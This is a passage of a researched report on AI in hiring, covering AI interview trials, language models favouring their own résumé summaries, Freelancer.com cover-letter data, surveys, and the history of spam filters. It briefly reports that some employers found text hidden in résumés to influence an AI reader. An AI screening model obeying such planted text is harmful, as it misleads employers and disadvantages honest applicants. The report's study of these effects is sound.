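eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer* reports that technical glitches disrupted about 7% of the AI interviews, and that recruiters took about twice as long to review the notes. If recruiters no longer conduct the interviews, they therefore save time only when an interview takes longer than reviewing the notes used to take.

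### An interview for every applicant

While PSG's AI did a job that people had been doing, *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment* (Aka, Palikot and colleagues, 2025) used AI to add an interview at a stage where employers normally can't afford one. The paper is a later version of *Better Together*, mentioned earlier. Two of its four authors are affiliated with micro1, the company whose AI interviewer they tested.

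In the larger of two trials, micro1 advertised a junior programming job and received 34,493 applications. It put a random group of applicants through ordinary screening, in which software scored résumés by keywords and recruiters decided whom to put forward. It asked the others to take a 30- to 40-minute AI interview first. A hiring manager then interviewed 35 finalists from each group without knowing how they had been screened. Of the finalists who had taken the AI interview, 19 passed, compared with 12 of the others.

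The résumé score was a poor guide partly because 1,400 applicants tied for the top mark. The AI interview could test the claims applicants made on their résumés. About 21% of those who completed it had listed a required skill in which the AI found no proficiency.

Seven extra passes among 70 finalists is weak evidence, however many people applied, and could be due to chance. The other trial makes the finding more convincing. All 1,108 candidates had completed the AI interview, but only some of the recruiters could read the reports from it. Of the candidates those recruiters chose, 46% passed the final interview, compared with 29% of those chosen from résumés alone. That gap is unlikely to be due to chance, though its true size could be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points.

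The AI reports help most with beginners. Aka and colleagues trained a statistical model on the platform's past data to predict who would pass the final interview. For junior jobs, it ranked a successful candidate above an unsuccessful one 62% of the time with ordinary information and 79% with the AI report. For other jobs, the report raised the figure from 78% to 86%.

But applicants have to spend time providing the extra information. The 5,560 people who completed the 35-minute interview in the larger trial spent over 3,200 hours on it in total, and 35 of them reached the final stage.

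### AI as the judge

In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) compared human and AI judgments of the same interviews. In 2024 they advertised three real technology jobs in the United States and randomly assigned 3,296 applicants to a recorded interview, a live online interview or no interview. In a recorded interview, applicants answer set questions on audio or video without an interviewer. Professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool each scored 1,019 completed interviews.

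A year later, the researchers looked up the applicants' careers on LinkedIn. The AI's scores were generally at least twice as good as the recruiters' at predicting whether applicants had found jobs and how senior those jobs were. The recruiters' scores varied with the time of day, bunched together and depended too much on the first answer. Shortlists based on the AI's scores also had a higher share of women, by over 10 percentage points, and of people from underrepresented racial minorities, by over 7 points.

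However, most Fortune 100 companies use this tool, so some applicants may have found work because it also scored them highly for another employer. If so, the tool was partly predicting its own effect on hiring. Getting a job also doesn't show that an applicant does it well.

Recorded interviews also drove many applicants away. About 85% continued with their application when there was no interview, compared with about 68% when there was a live interview (a group of only 94 people) and about 40% when there was a recorded one. Recorded interviews deterred some of the most qualified applicants, and women were 5 percentage points less likely than men to complete one. In a separate survey experiment, people expected to face more competitors when the interview was recorded and thought it less fair.

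At micro1, 75% of people invited to the AI interview didn't complete it. Aka and colleagues see some useful sorting in this. An applicant's predicted chance of passing explained little about who dropped out. Five months later, 16% of the dropouts reported a new job on LinkedIn, compared with 21% of those who took the interview and failed. Those who took it were probably looking harder for work. Completing a 35-minute interview can therefore signal interest because it takes time and effort, as writing a tailored letter used to. But Avery and colleagues' results suggest that the interview may also put off people the employer would most like to hire, perhaps because they have other options.

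These three field experiments are the best evidence that employers can defend themselves with AI and choose better as a result. They support using AI to collect and compare evidence about applicants more strongly than using it to read résumés.

### When a model reads what a model wrote

The Dutch researchers also had ChatGPT grade the students' letters. It gave higher marks to the letters it had helped write, although the researchers had not told it which ones those were.

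Xu and colleagues tested this preference more directly. They removed the opening summary from each résumé, typically about 50 words, and had a model write a new one from the rest. The model then saw only the two summaries and picked the stronger. The researchers defined bias as the chance that the model picks its own summary minus the chance that it picks the human one. After controlling for writing quality, they found a bias of 82% for GPT-4o, meaning it would choose its own summary 91% of the time. GPT-4o and the two other models in the table below favoured their own summaries even when human judges had preferred the human-written ones.

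The researchers tried two remedies. In one, they told the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text. In the other, they had two much smaller models vote alongside it.

| Model judging the résumés | Original bias | With the instruction | With the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 82% | 61% | 30% |
| LLaMA 3.3-70B | 79% | 30% | 23% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72% | 60% | 29% |

The vote reduced the bias more, but choosing at random would too. An employer can't tell from these figures whether the panel picks better candidates, and two very small models can outvote the one that is probably the best judge.

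Applicants may not need to know which model the employer uses. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to those of the other two models, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's to its own, and LLaMA showed little preference once the researchers controlled for quality. The strongest and most consistent bias was against human writing. The 23% to 60% advantage on the shortlist is also over people who write for themselves, so we can infer little from it about two applicants who use different models.

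In the simulation that produced those figures, ten résumés competed for four interviews. Five had summaries written by humans and five had summaries written by the model that judged them. When the advantage was 60%, each AI-assisted résumé had about a 49% chance of an interview and each of the others about 31%. If all ten applicants had used the model, each would have had a 40% chance. The advantage therefore moves interviews from one group of applicants to the other, and it encourages adoption as the tool did in the example of two applicants and one job.

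The Dutch recruiters, by contrast, gave applicants no clear reason to use AI. Employers that respond to AI-written applications by automating résumé screening may therefore lead more applicants to use AI.

### Choosing the interviewer

In the PSG trial, nearly four in five applicants in the group that could choose between a human and an AI interviewer chose the AI, according to eWeek. Applicants pick the interviewer they expect to do better with, so a score of 70 is less impressive from someone who chose their interviewer than from someone who had no choice. An employer that treats the two scores alike will overrate some applicants.

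Jabarian and Reshidi used data from the trial to model the effects of letting applicants choose their interviewer, according to Chicago Booth's summary of their results. If the employer ignores the choice, applicants gain and the employer loses, because it hires more people, including more poor matches. If the employer takes the choice into account and applicants don't realise it, hiring becomes more accurate, which helps the most able applicants and hurts the least able. When both sides understand what the choice reveals, the employer and the most able applicants still gain slightly, but the least able remain worse off than if the employer had assigned interviewers at random.

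So offering people a choice can harm some of them. In the simulations, total welfare was highest when the employer combined human and AI screening.

### What changes when everyone adopts

When a trial gives a writing tool to only some of the applicants in a market, they may get jobs that would otherwise have gone to other applicants. Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 jobs and a random half of them get the tool. If 52 jobs go to people with the tool and 48 to the others, the tool appears to increase hiring by 8%, but there would still be only 100 jobs if everyone had it. Comparing the two groups can't show whether the 8% that Wiles and colleagues found was entirely a transfer of this kind or included work that employers would otherwise not have given to anyone.

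The benefit to a single employer can be misleading in the same way. If AI interviews help one company find seven better programmers, some of them would otherwise have worked elsewhere. The economy gains only to the extent that they contribute more in the new job, or that someone who would have been out of work finds a job.

The time applicants spend on interviews also grows with adoption. A 35-minute interview is reasonable for one job that somebody really wants, but if every employer asks for an AI interview, a person applying for 100 jobs needs 58 hours. Some people would apply for fewer jobs, which would ease congestion. Others would look for software to help them through the interviews. In the larger micro1 trial, recruiters already had to disqualify people who appeared to be using other programs during the interview. A short trial can't show how informative the reports will be once applicants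 have had years to find weaknesses in them.

Widespread use of one tool would also make its mistakes more serious. Suppose an able person applies to five employers, each with a 30% chance of wrongly rejecting them. If the employers make their mistakes independently, all five reject this person about one time in 400. If they all use the same tool and it gives all five the same result, all five reject this person 30% of the time. A trial with one employer would find a 30% error rate in both cases.

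Employers also change how they read applications once they know that applicants have an AI writing tool. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) found that the correlation between tailored letters and callbacks fell by 51% after Freelancer.com introduced its AI letter-writing tool. A trial in which recruiters don't know about the tool can't measure this response.

*Labor market signals* models a whole job market, using the Dutch results to set how much AI distorts letters. It estimates that the resulting mismatches lower efficiency by up to 0.8%. Employers in the model give all applications less weight but can't add a new kind of test, so the estimate leaves out any benefit from the AI interviews that improved selection elsewhere.

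A more direct test would give a tool to all applicants in some cities or occupations and to none in others, then compare total hires, the time applicants and employers spent, and how well the new employees did their jobs.

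## Hiring records and surveys since ChatGPT

Freelancer.com's records come closer than these trials to showing what happens when a whole market has AI. They run from before ChatGPT to well after its release, and two teams of economists have used them to study how AI affected cover letters.

### What a tailored letter was worth

In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert studied 2.7 million applications for about 61,000 coding jobs that employers posted between January 2021 and July 2024. The jobs had budgets of $30 to $250. Each application consisted of a short letter and a bid, the price the worker asked for the whole job.

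To measure tailoring, a language model graded the letters on nine criteria. Five concerned the particular job, such as whether the writer had read the details of the post, and these counted double. The other four were more general, such as whether the English was clear. A letter that was more than 96% identical to another by the same worker got no credit for the five job-specific criteria. Scores could range from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's grades matched a human reader's at least as closely as two human readers' grades matched each other.

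The study measures effort as the time between opening the job post and sending the application. Before ChatGPT, this averaged about a minute and a half, so these letters took far less work than letters for permanent jobs. Still, when the same worker spent longer on an application, the letter usually scored higher. Among workers who won a job, those who had spent longer on the application were also more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. A tailored letter was therefore a costly signal of the kind Spence described.

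Before ChatGPT, a score one standard deviation higher (about 3 points) improved a worker's chance of winning the job as much as lowering the bid by $26. Bids averaged about $149. By the spring and summer of 2024, one standard deviation was worth only $15, even though scores had become more spread out and a standard deviation covered more points. The value of each point fell from about $9 to about $3.

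Letters from the site's own AI tool scored an average of 11.9, compared with 5.2 for letters written before ChatGPT. But among these AI-written letters, the ones applicants spent more time on scored slightly lower, and across the whole market the score no longer predicted a five-star rating. Time spent still predicted good work almost as well as before. Employers can't see how much time an applicant spent, and if Freelancer.com showed them, applicants could leave the page open for longer.

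A comparison of 2021 with 2024 could reflect many other changes, but the timing suggests that AI was responsible. Before ChatGPT, a score 3 points higher was associated with a 30% to 40% better chance of winning the job. This advantage began to shrink after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and fell to about 10% after Freelancer.com introduced its own tool in April 2023.

### A simulated market without informative letters

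The records don't directly show whether employers hired less able workers, and they can't be used to separate the letters' loss of value from other effects of AI, such as faster coding. Galdin and Silbert therefore built a model of the market and fitted it to the data from before ChatGPT. They simulated what would happen if letters took no effort to write and gave employers no information, with everything else unchanged.

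The model infers ability from the time workers spend on applications. Spending a time e costs a worker of ability a

e² ÷ (2 × exp(a)),

so a little more time costs e ÷ exp(a) per minute, which is less for abler workers. People stop when another minute would cost more than it adds to their expected earnings. Suppose it would add the same amount for two workers, but one stops after one minute and the other after four. The model then infers that exp(a) is four times as high for the worker who kept going. "Ability" here means something narrower than skill at coding, although employers in the model value it at $52 per standard deviation.

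| Outcome | Simulated change |
|---|---|
| Hiring of the ablest fifth of workers | −19% |
| Hiring of the least able fifth | +14% |
| Average winning bid | −5% |
| Chance that a job post leads to a hire | −1.5% |
| Workers' total gain | −4% |
| Employers' total gain | Less than +1% |
| Total gain to both | −1% |

A large change in who gets hired can cost little overall, as an example with partly invented numbers shows. Suppose the most able fifth of workers at first win 30 of every 100 jobs. A 19% fall moves about six of those jobs to other people. If employers value each replacement at $100 less, they lose about $6 per job, averaged over all 100. But the average winning bid falls by just over $5 in the simulation, so employers end up less than $1 per job worse off.

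The lower bids are a transfer from workers to employers, so they don't explain why total welfare falls so little. One reason is that less able workers tend to have lower costs, so they give up less by taking the job. If the six replacements each give up $40 less, that recovers more than $2 of the $6. Workers also save the time they used to spend on letters. And employers were already making many mistakes, because the correlation between a letter's score and its writer's ability was only 0.55.

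Able workers with high costs lose the most. They can't compete on price, and employers hire them 24% less often. Hiring of the least able workers with the highest costs rises by 39%, though from a low level.

The 1% is a rough figure. The model leaves out congestion, since it holds the number of applicants fixed and does not count the time employers spend reading. Employers in the model also cannot add a test or an interview, which could reduce the loss. More than a quarter of the workers appear to have negative costs, as if they would pay to be hired. Galdin and Silbert attribute this to the value of a good review for winning later jobs, which is not in the model.

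In the real market, the average winning bid fell from $113 before ChatGPT to $108 afterwards, close to the 5% fall in the simulation. This only weakly supports the model, because AI may also have made the coding itself cheaper.

In Tuck School of Business' *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests hiring someone for the first 10% of a job before offering the rest. Trying out three people on a $100 job would cost $30, of which $20 would pay for duplicate work. That is more than the average loss in the example above, so trials make most sense for larger jobs.

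### The effect of a one-click letter

*Signaling in the Age of AI* covers a shorter period on the same site, Freelancer.com. It analyzes about 5.5 million applications for web programming and internet marketing jobs from January to September 2023. In April, the site gave members on its more expensive plans a button that wrote a cover letter based on the job post. Employers couldn't see who had the button or who had used it.

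Cui and colleagues estimated the tool's effect using difference-in-differences, which compares how outcomes changed for people with the tool and for people without it. For example, callbacks (private messages from an employer) might rise from 7% to 8% of applications among members with the tool, and from 5% to 5.5% among the others. Whatever raised callbacks by half a percentage point for people without the tool probably did the same for people with it, which leaves the other half point as the tool's effect.

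The method assumes that both groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount. OpenAI released GPT-4 five weeks before the tool's launch, and members on the more expensive plans may have used GPT-4 more. When Cui and colleagues allowed for a separate effect of GPT-4, their estimate fell by half, to an increase of 0.43 percentage points from a starting rate of about 7%. People with access used the tool for only a minority of their letters, so this implies a gain of about 3.6 points, or 51%, for each letter that came from the tool.

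This gain was borderline statistically significant, and it faded after two months even though the letters stayed just as tailored. Employers may have learned to give tailored letters less weight. Part of the gain may also have come at the expense of applicants without the tool. The share of jobs that led to a callback, a hire or completed work didn't visibly change.

Cui and colleagues measured tailoring by how many keywords a letter shared with the job post, giving rarer words more weight. The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51%, as mentioned earlier, and the link with job offers weakened by 79%, even though the tool wrote only about 17% of the letters.

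A minority of AI-written letters can have this effect because they make up a large share of the best letters. Suppose 10% of handwritten letters and all AI-written ones are excellent. If AI writes 17 of every 100 letters, about 25 are excellent, and AI wrote two-thirds of those. An employer who can't tell which ones AI wrote has to give every excellent letter less weight.

Employers instead gave more weight to the site's ranking of applicants, which reflects their past reviews. The ranking's link with callbacks strengthened by only 5%, but it was already strong. The increase in callback rate associated with one standard deviation more tailoring shrank by roughly a third of a percentage point, while the increase associated with a ranking one standard deviation higher grew by about the same amount. The ranking did not become a better predictor of who got the job.

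This may mean that employers trusted reviews more, or that they stopped reading sooner, since the site lists applicants in order of rank. Either way, reviews look like a poor replacement for the information letters used to provide. Galdin and Silbert estimate that reputation, country and time of arrival together explain only about 3% of the variation in ability. Reviews may still show other things, such as whether someone delivers on time.

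### Comparing the two studies

In both studies, tailoring predicted success much less well after the tools spread, while employers filled nearly as many jobs as before. The results were similar even though one study used a language model to grade letters and the other counted keywords.

The two studies start from different points. Cui and colleagues begin after the release of ChatGPT, so they measure what a one-click tool added to a market where some people already had AI. Their comparison group gives stronger evidence that the tool itself caused the changes in letters and callbacks. Galdin and Silbert capture more of the change since 2021, and only they estimate, using a model, how it affected the ability of the people hired.

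The simulated loss of 1% is compatible with the steady hiring that Cui and colleagues observed. A 1.5% fall in hiring would be hard to see in their data, and employers can get as many jobs done as before with less able workers. Cui and colleagues also warn that this early result comes from a site where past reviews are easy to find; people looking for a first job have no reviews.

The studies seem to disagree about whether editing AI-written letters helps. In Cui and colleagues' data, workers sent more than three-quarters of these letters within a minute of generating them. When the same worker spent 3.5 minutes longer on one, the chance of winning the job was about 50% higher. But Galdin and Silbert found that extra time slightly lowered an AI-written letter's tailoring score. Perhaps editing adds something the score doesn't measure, such as a mention of a similar project. Workers may also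 edit more when a job suits them, in which case the editing itself might do little.

### More applications for each opening

Galdin and Silbert's records also show how crowded the market became. The last row of the table gives the number of jobs in their sample divided by the length of each period.

| | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per job | 29 | 63 |
| Applications the employer considered, per job | About 12 | About 17 |
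| Different applicants | 92,000 | 134,000 |
| Applications per applicant | 10.4 | 12.8 |
| Jobs posted per month | About 1,440 | About 1,380 |

Employers posted nearly as many jobs per month as before, so a shortage of jobs on the site explains little of the increase in applications. Most of the increase came from more people applying, and the rest from each person applying more often. AI could have caused both by making it easier for newcomers to apply, but people who had lost work elsewhere may also have turned to the site. Workers who had never won a job there sent 21% of the applications after ChatGPT's release, up from 13% before it.

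Each job attracted 34 more applications, but judging by employers' clicks and scrolling, they considered only about five more. An application's chance of success fell by 55%, almost entirely because each job had more applications.

Counts from the wider job market are harder to interpret. The Greenhouse increase mentioned earlier, from about 100 to 291 applications per hire, is measured from early 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT, so AI can't have caused all of it. LinkedIn reported in 2025 that applications had risen 45% in a single year, a figure Cui and colleagues cite. LinkedIn's chief executive has since given an increase of only 30% from before the pandemic. That figure seems to be per job seeker, while the 45% is for all applications, which can grow faster if more people are looking for work.

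The number of applications per opening equals the number of job seekers per opening multiplied by the number of applications each one sends. If there are two job seekers per opening and each sends 50 applications, the average opening gets 100. If layoffs raise the ratio to three and each person starts sending 100, the average opening gets 300. AI would not explain all of the doubling in applications per person, because people also apply more widely when jobs are scarce.

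Recruiting Headlines' *Trust in Hiring Process Eroding For Both Candidates and Employers* describes a 2026 survey of more than 1,500 American adults by Employ Inc., which sells hiring software. Employ calls the current job market an "employer's market", yet the share of respondents actively looking for a job fell from 42% to 35%. If that holds more widely, the crowding comes from fewer openings or more applications per person rather than more job seekers.

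Employers also advertise jobs they aren't trying to fill. These "ghost jobs" make up 18% to 22% of posts in a typical quarter, according to Greenhouse data reported by Axios (2026). If a fifth of posts are ghost jobs, an applicant has to send 25 applications to reach 20 real openings, even if nobody uses AI.

The most direct evidence of escalation comes from applicants' own explanations for applying more. In a Greenhouse survey reported by HR Dive, 49% of job seekers in the United States said they applied to more positions just to get past automated filters. This suggests that screening leads to some of the applications that employers then need software to screen. However, the answer doesn't show how many extra applications they sent, and people may blame the filters when the real problem is a lack of jobs.

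### How many people use AI

Most surveys of AI use in hiring come from Greenhouse. In July 2025, 67% of the American candidates it surveyed said they used AI tools in their job search, and 22% said they used bots to apply, according to UNLEASH (2025). UNLEASH's *Greenhouse* reports that a later Greenhouse survey put AI use at 74% in the United States and 78% in Europe. Greenhouse says it surveyed 2,900 job seekers and 1,236 recruiters and hiring managers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland and Germany. The rise from 67% to 74% may reflect different respondents or questions as well as wider use.

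The figures for employers depend even more on the question. In the later survey, 53% of American recruiters said that AI or an applicant-tracking system did some of their screening, but applicant-tracking systems were filtering applications by keyword long before ChatGPT. Resume Genius' *2026 Hiring Trends Report* (2026) finds that 87% of 1,500 American hiring managers work for a company that uses AI in at least one part of hiring, which could mean only writing job advertisements. Neither figure measures how many employers let AI reject applicants.

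The figures for cheating also depend on wording. Greenhouse found that 65% of American hiring managers had caught applicants using AI deceptively, for example by reading from an AI-written script (Fortune, 2025). HR Dive's figure is 91%, but it includes managers who only suspected AI-driven misrepresentation.

Survey results on AI interviews are also mixed. By May 2026, about 63% of American applicants had taken one, according to Axios. Greenhouse's *63% of Job Seekers Have Faced an AI Interview* reports that 38% came away with a better view of the employer and 34% with a worse one. In the United Kingdom and Ireland, only 8% of job seekers told Greenhouse they would refuse an AI interview outright. Yet many applicants drop out when asked to take one, as in micro1's trial, perhaps because they decide that the particular job isn't worth the trouble. Human Resources Director's *AI in hiring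 leaves most job seekers rejected without a conversation* (2026) reports that the 2,832 job seekers in another Greenhouse survey would accept AI interviews only with human review and clear rules.

### Real applicants rejected as AI

*No recruiting team can talk to thousands of people* (Cawley, November 2026) reports that 90% of recruiters admitted turning away real candidates they had thought were AI. The figure appears to come from a Greenhouse survey of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in the United States, the United Kingdom, Ireland, Germany and Australia, described in *Is That Applicant Real?* (Employment Practices Solutions, 2026). *Employers believe qualified candidates failing to make interview stage over AI-generated applications* (Kitson, 2026) reports that 89% of the 500 respondents in the United Kingdom and Ireland believed they had turned away real candidates because the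 applications seemed fake or AI-generated.

This does not mean that 90% of suspicions are wrong. If each recruiter rejected 230 applications on suspicion, and one in every 100 of these came from an honest applicant, about 90% of recruiters would have rejected at least one honest applicant. The survey result would be much the same if half of the suspicions were wrong.

Surveys and hiring records can give very different figures for ghost jobs. In a 2024 survey by MyPerfectResume, which Fortune (2026) cites, 81% of recruiters said their employer posted ghost jobs. Greenhouse counted only about a fifth of all posts as ghost jobs.

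The answers are also partly guesses, because recruiters seldom learn more about the people they reject. And "fake or AI-generated" covers two suspicions: that the applicant is an impostor, or that a real person used AI. A recruiter who rejects a real person for using AI may be right about the AI and still lose a good candidate. An employer could estimate its error rate by interviewing a random sample of the people it was about to reject on suspicion.

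Still, such mistakes are probably common. The Dutch recruiters who tried to pick out AI-assisted letters did no better than chance. A later section covers the accuracy of software that claims to detect AI text. Recruiters also have reason to be suspicious, since 55% of employers in Kitson's figures had seen applicants claim skills they didn't have, and 25% had found text hidden in résumés to influence an AI reader.

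Suspicion takes up both employers' and applicants' time. Nine in ten of the British and Irish employers had changed their hiring process because of fake or AI-generated applications, and nearly half of those had added another human interview. *AI-Generated CVs Are Slowing UK Hiring* (Gentle, 2026) cites research by the recruitment company Robert Half in which 67% of British hiring managers said that screening for AI-written material had slowed hiring.

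Chait, of Greenhouse, argues that employers should offer every applicant an AI voice interview, since only five in 100 applications now lead to any interview. Greenhouse promotes these interviews, but the survey's support for them is less clear than the company's sales pitch suggests. Of the employers who already used them, 63% said they could assess more candidates, but only 36% said they had found strong candidates they would otherwise have missed.

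*Neither side thinks hiring is working* (Cawley, 2026) reports that young job seekers are rewriting their CVs for fear of sounding like AI. If they wrote the originals themselves, employers learn nothing new about them from the rewrite. Gentle would rather employers check whether the experience on a CV is real than try to work out who wrote it. That would spare honest applicants the rewriting, though the checking would still take work.

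## The long record of spam and spam filters

Employers have had about four years to adapt to AI-written applications, while email providers have fought automated junk for about three decades. Laurie and Clayton estimated in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (2004) that the average email user received about 80 spam messages and 45 legitimate ones a day. Spam later grew to 80–90% of all email, according to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013). People kept using email anyway, mostly because of defences that don't depend on a message's content.

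### How a filter scores a message

Many early filters used naive Bayes, which compares how often each word appears in known spam and in legitimate mail. Suppose half of all incoming mail is spam, so the odds that a message is spam start at 1 to 1. If "pharmacy" appears in 8% of spam and 0.2% of legitimate mail, it is 40 times as common in spam. A message containing it then has odds of 40 to 1, or a probability of about 98%, of being spam. If "meeting" appears in 1% of spam and 10% of legitimate mail, a message with both words has odds of 40 × 1/10, or 4 to 1, which is a probability of 80%. The method is called "naive" because it treats each word as if it appeared independently of the others.

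The filter also needs a cut-off, and blocking a legitimate message is usually worse than delivering spam. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues gave their filter 1 point for each correct decision and deducted 1 for each spam message it delivered and 10 for each legitimate message it blocked. If the odds that a message is spam are s to 1, blocking is better when s − 10 is greater than 1 − s, or when s is above 5.5. With that cut-off, the filter blocks the message that mentions only a pharmacy and delivers the one that also mentions a meeting. If the penalty for blocking a legitimate message is 1,000 points, the cut-off rises to about 500 to 1.

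Spammers can get past filters by making their messages look more ordinary, and this works better against a filter set to avoid blocking legitimate mail.

### A game between sender and filter

Dalvi and colleagues modelled this as a game. The spammer loses 1 for each change to a message and gains 20 for each message delivered, so the spammer gives up if a message needs more than 20 changes. They tested the game on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. The table shows how many of the 481 got through with the 10-point penalty.

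| Spammer's changes | Ordinary filter | Filter that expects changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | Not tested |
| Adding words | 481 | 93 |
| Replacing words with synonyms | 408 | 164 |

Once spammers could add words, the ordinary filter stopped none of their spam. The improved filter worked out which original messages a spammer would have turned into the one that arrived, and counted the probability of those originals as evidence of spam. It treated a message just below the ordinary filter's cut-off as suspicious, because a spammer would have stopped editing there.

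This result assumes that each side knows the other's costs and that the spammer doesn't expect the improved filter. Dalvi and colleagues also ran the game for many rounds with spammers who added words, and it never settled. The added words became signs of spam, so the spammers dropped them. The words then stopped being signs of spam, and the spammers used them again. The filter's performance alternated between two levels.

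In *A Game Theoretical Framework for Adversarial Learning*, Kantarcioglu, Xi and Clifton investigate whether a contest like the one between spammers and filters can reach an equilibrium. Even if it doesn't, it need not get steadily worse. A similar contest may be starting in hiring, where some young job seekers now rewrite their CVs to sound less like AI. If enough people do this, plain writing will stop being evidence that a person wrote the CV.

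### What spam earned and what it cost

The best evidence on spammers' sales dates from 2008, when computer scientists infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam. They changed the links in some messages so that anyone who clicked reached a harmless copy of the advertised site. Over 26 days they tracked about 350 million messages for an online pharmacy. These led to about 10,500 visits and 28 attempted purchases, or about one attempted purchase for every 12 million messages.

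The purchases would have brought in $2,732, or about $8 per million messages. Paying someone else to send the messages would have cost around $80 per million, so the researchers suspected that Storm's owners ran the pharmacy campaign themselves, using computers they had already hijacked. This was only one campaign, but it suggests how thin the margins could be. A charge of a thousandth of a cent per message would have cost more than the campaign's revenue.

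*The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley, 2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. Each dollar of revenue came with about $100 of costs to other people. In the earlier example of two applicants and one job, the only applicant with AI gained 2 and the rival lost 3, or 1.5 for each unit gained.

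The ratio of 100 is now dated, and it compares American costs with worldwide revenue. It also uses revenue instead of profit, so the harm per dollar of profit was higher. But Rao and Reiley point out that the costs would have been much higher without firms' investment in anti-spam technology. Spending on filters is part of the waste that spam causes, but it can still be worthwhile once spammers exist.

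### Judging the sender instead of the text

Rewording a message doesn't change where it came from, so email providers share lists of internet addresses that have sent spam. During the Storm study, 81% of the roughly 41,000 hijacked computers that sent delivery reports appeared on one such list. Most were on it before the researchers saw them receive orders to send spam, and half of the rest appeared within an hour and a half. Receiving mail servers accepted only about 24% of the pharmacy messages, although they refused some because the recipient's address didn't exist.

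A sender's reputation is of little use if anyone can borrow it, and email originally let people put any address they liked in the "From" line. Three technical standards now make this harder:

- SPF lets the owner of a domain, such as a bank's web address, list the servers that may send its mail.
- DKIM adds a digital signature, which shows that the domain's owner approved the message and that nobody has altered the signed parts.
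- DMARC lets the owner tell other providers what to do with messages that fail these checks.

A spammer can register a new domain and pass every check. But complaints count against that domain, and the spammer can't benefit from a bank's reputation.

In February 2024 Google and Yahoo began requiring bulk senders to use all three standards. Google defines bulk senders as those that send about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts. Bulk senders must also let people unsubscribe from marketing messages with one click and keep the share of messages that users report as spam below 0.3%. Microsoft introduced similar authentication rules for Outlook in 2025. Google reported that Gmail users received 65% fewer unauthenticated messages in 2024. Spam may have fallen by much less, since some of the unauthenticated messages were probably legitimate mail from careless senders, and spammers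 can authenticate their mail too.

*An Investigation of Large Language Models and Their Vulnerabilities in Spam Detection* (2025) cites a detection rate of 99.9% for Google's filters. At that rate, someone who gets 80 spam messages a day would see one in their inbox about every 12 days. But this figure leaves out the legitimate mail that filters block. If a filter wrongly blocks one in every 1,000 legitimate messages, a person who receives 45 a day loses about 16 a year. One of those might be a job offer that the recipient never finds out about.

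Judging senders by their history also puts small and new senders at a disadvantage. A charity that runs its own mail server may send too few messages to earn a good reputation, so large providers may treat its mail as suspicious. A shared blocklist can block mail from people who don't know that a spammer has hijacked their computer. Small organisations can often avoid these problems by sending their mail through a large provider, but this gives a few companies more power over who can reach whom.

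### Paying in computing time

In 1992 the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed requiring a sender's computer to do a calculation for each email. Adam Back later independently invented the best-known version, Hashcash. The sender's computer combines the recipient's address, the time and an extra number, and a function turns them into a random-looking string of digits. The computer keeps changing the extra number until the string starts with enough zeros. If the string must start with 20 zeros in binary, this takes about a million tries on average, but the recipient's computer can check the answer in one. A spammer needs a new answer for each recipient, because the address is part of the calculation.

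Laurie and Clayton calculated how hard the puzzle would have to be. They assumed a spammer who buys 100 computers, pays about $1 a day to run each one and wants to earn $100 a day. Each computer must then bring in $2 a day. Spammers in 2004 charged roughly 0.005 cents per message, but Laurie and Clayton thought the price could return to its earlier level of 0.1 cents because products such as fake medicines had high profit margins. At that price, each computer needs to send 2,000 messages a day, so a puzzle would have to take at least 43 seconds to keep the spammer from exceeding the $100 target.

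Storm's results suggest that this estimate of what spam could earn was too high. Its pharmacy campaign brought in less than 0.001 cents per message, so by the same arithmetic a puzzle lasting about a third of a second would have been enough. That arithmetic assumes that spammers buy their computers, though, and Storm's owners didn't.

In their other calculation, Laurie and Clayton assume that spammers control a million hijacked machines. Cutting spam to 1% of the volume of legitimate mail would mean limiting each machine to 250 messages a day, so the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds, or nearly six minutes. A person who wanted to send ten emails would have to leave their computer working for almost an hour.

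The average computer sent only about 60 legitimate messages a day, excluding mailing lists, but some sent far more. Laurie and Clayton examined the outgoing mail of about 50,000 customers of a British internet provider. The limits from the two calculations would have stopped 0.6% to 1.6% of them from sending their usual mail. Many people switch on a computer shortly before they use it, so they couldn't spread the work over a whole day. If applied by the hour, the limits would have affected 5% to 13% of legitimate users.

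Computational postage was the reverse of Spence's costly signal, because honest senders used their own computers while spammers used other people's.

In a mailing-list exchange that year, Adam Back said he was using Hashcash to reduce false positives, not requiring it from everyone. A solved puzzle could help a message get past a filter, but messages without one could still arrive. He also mentioned a system that requires postage only for introductions, so regular correspondents need none. Laurie replied in *Proof-of-work analysis* (2004) that such additions might change the calculations but would also bring many complications, and that postage "cannot be a complete solution in itself". Exempting regular correspondents would help friends and colleagues more than job applicants, who are usually strangers to the employer.

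Other researchers later proposed varying the postage by sender. For example, a provider could give easier puzzles to senders with good reputations, but the system would then rely heavily on reputation to stop spam. The section on rationing attention covers monetary fees, which avoid the problem of stolen computing time.

### Spam written by AI

Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) describes a study by the security company and researchers from Columbia University and the University of Chicago. The team ran AI-detection software on unwanted and malicious emails from February 2022 to April 2025. People almost certainly wrote the messages sent before ChatGPT's release, so the team could use those messages to measure how often the software mistook human writing for AI writing. For example, if the software flagged 2% of those messages and 52% of later ones, and it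 caught all AI-written text, then about 51% of the later messages came from AI.

The researchers estimated that by April 2025, AI wrote 51% of spam. The share was only 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal typically asks a senior employee to transfer money.

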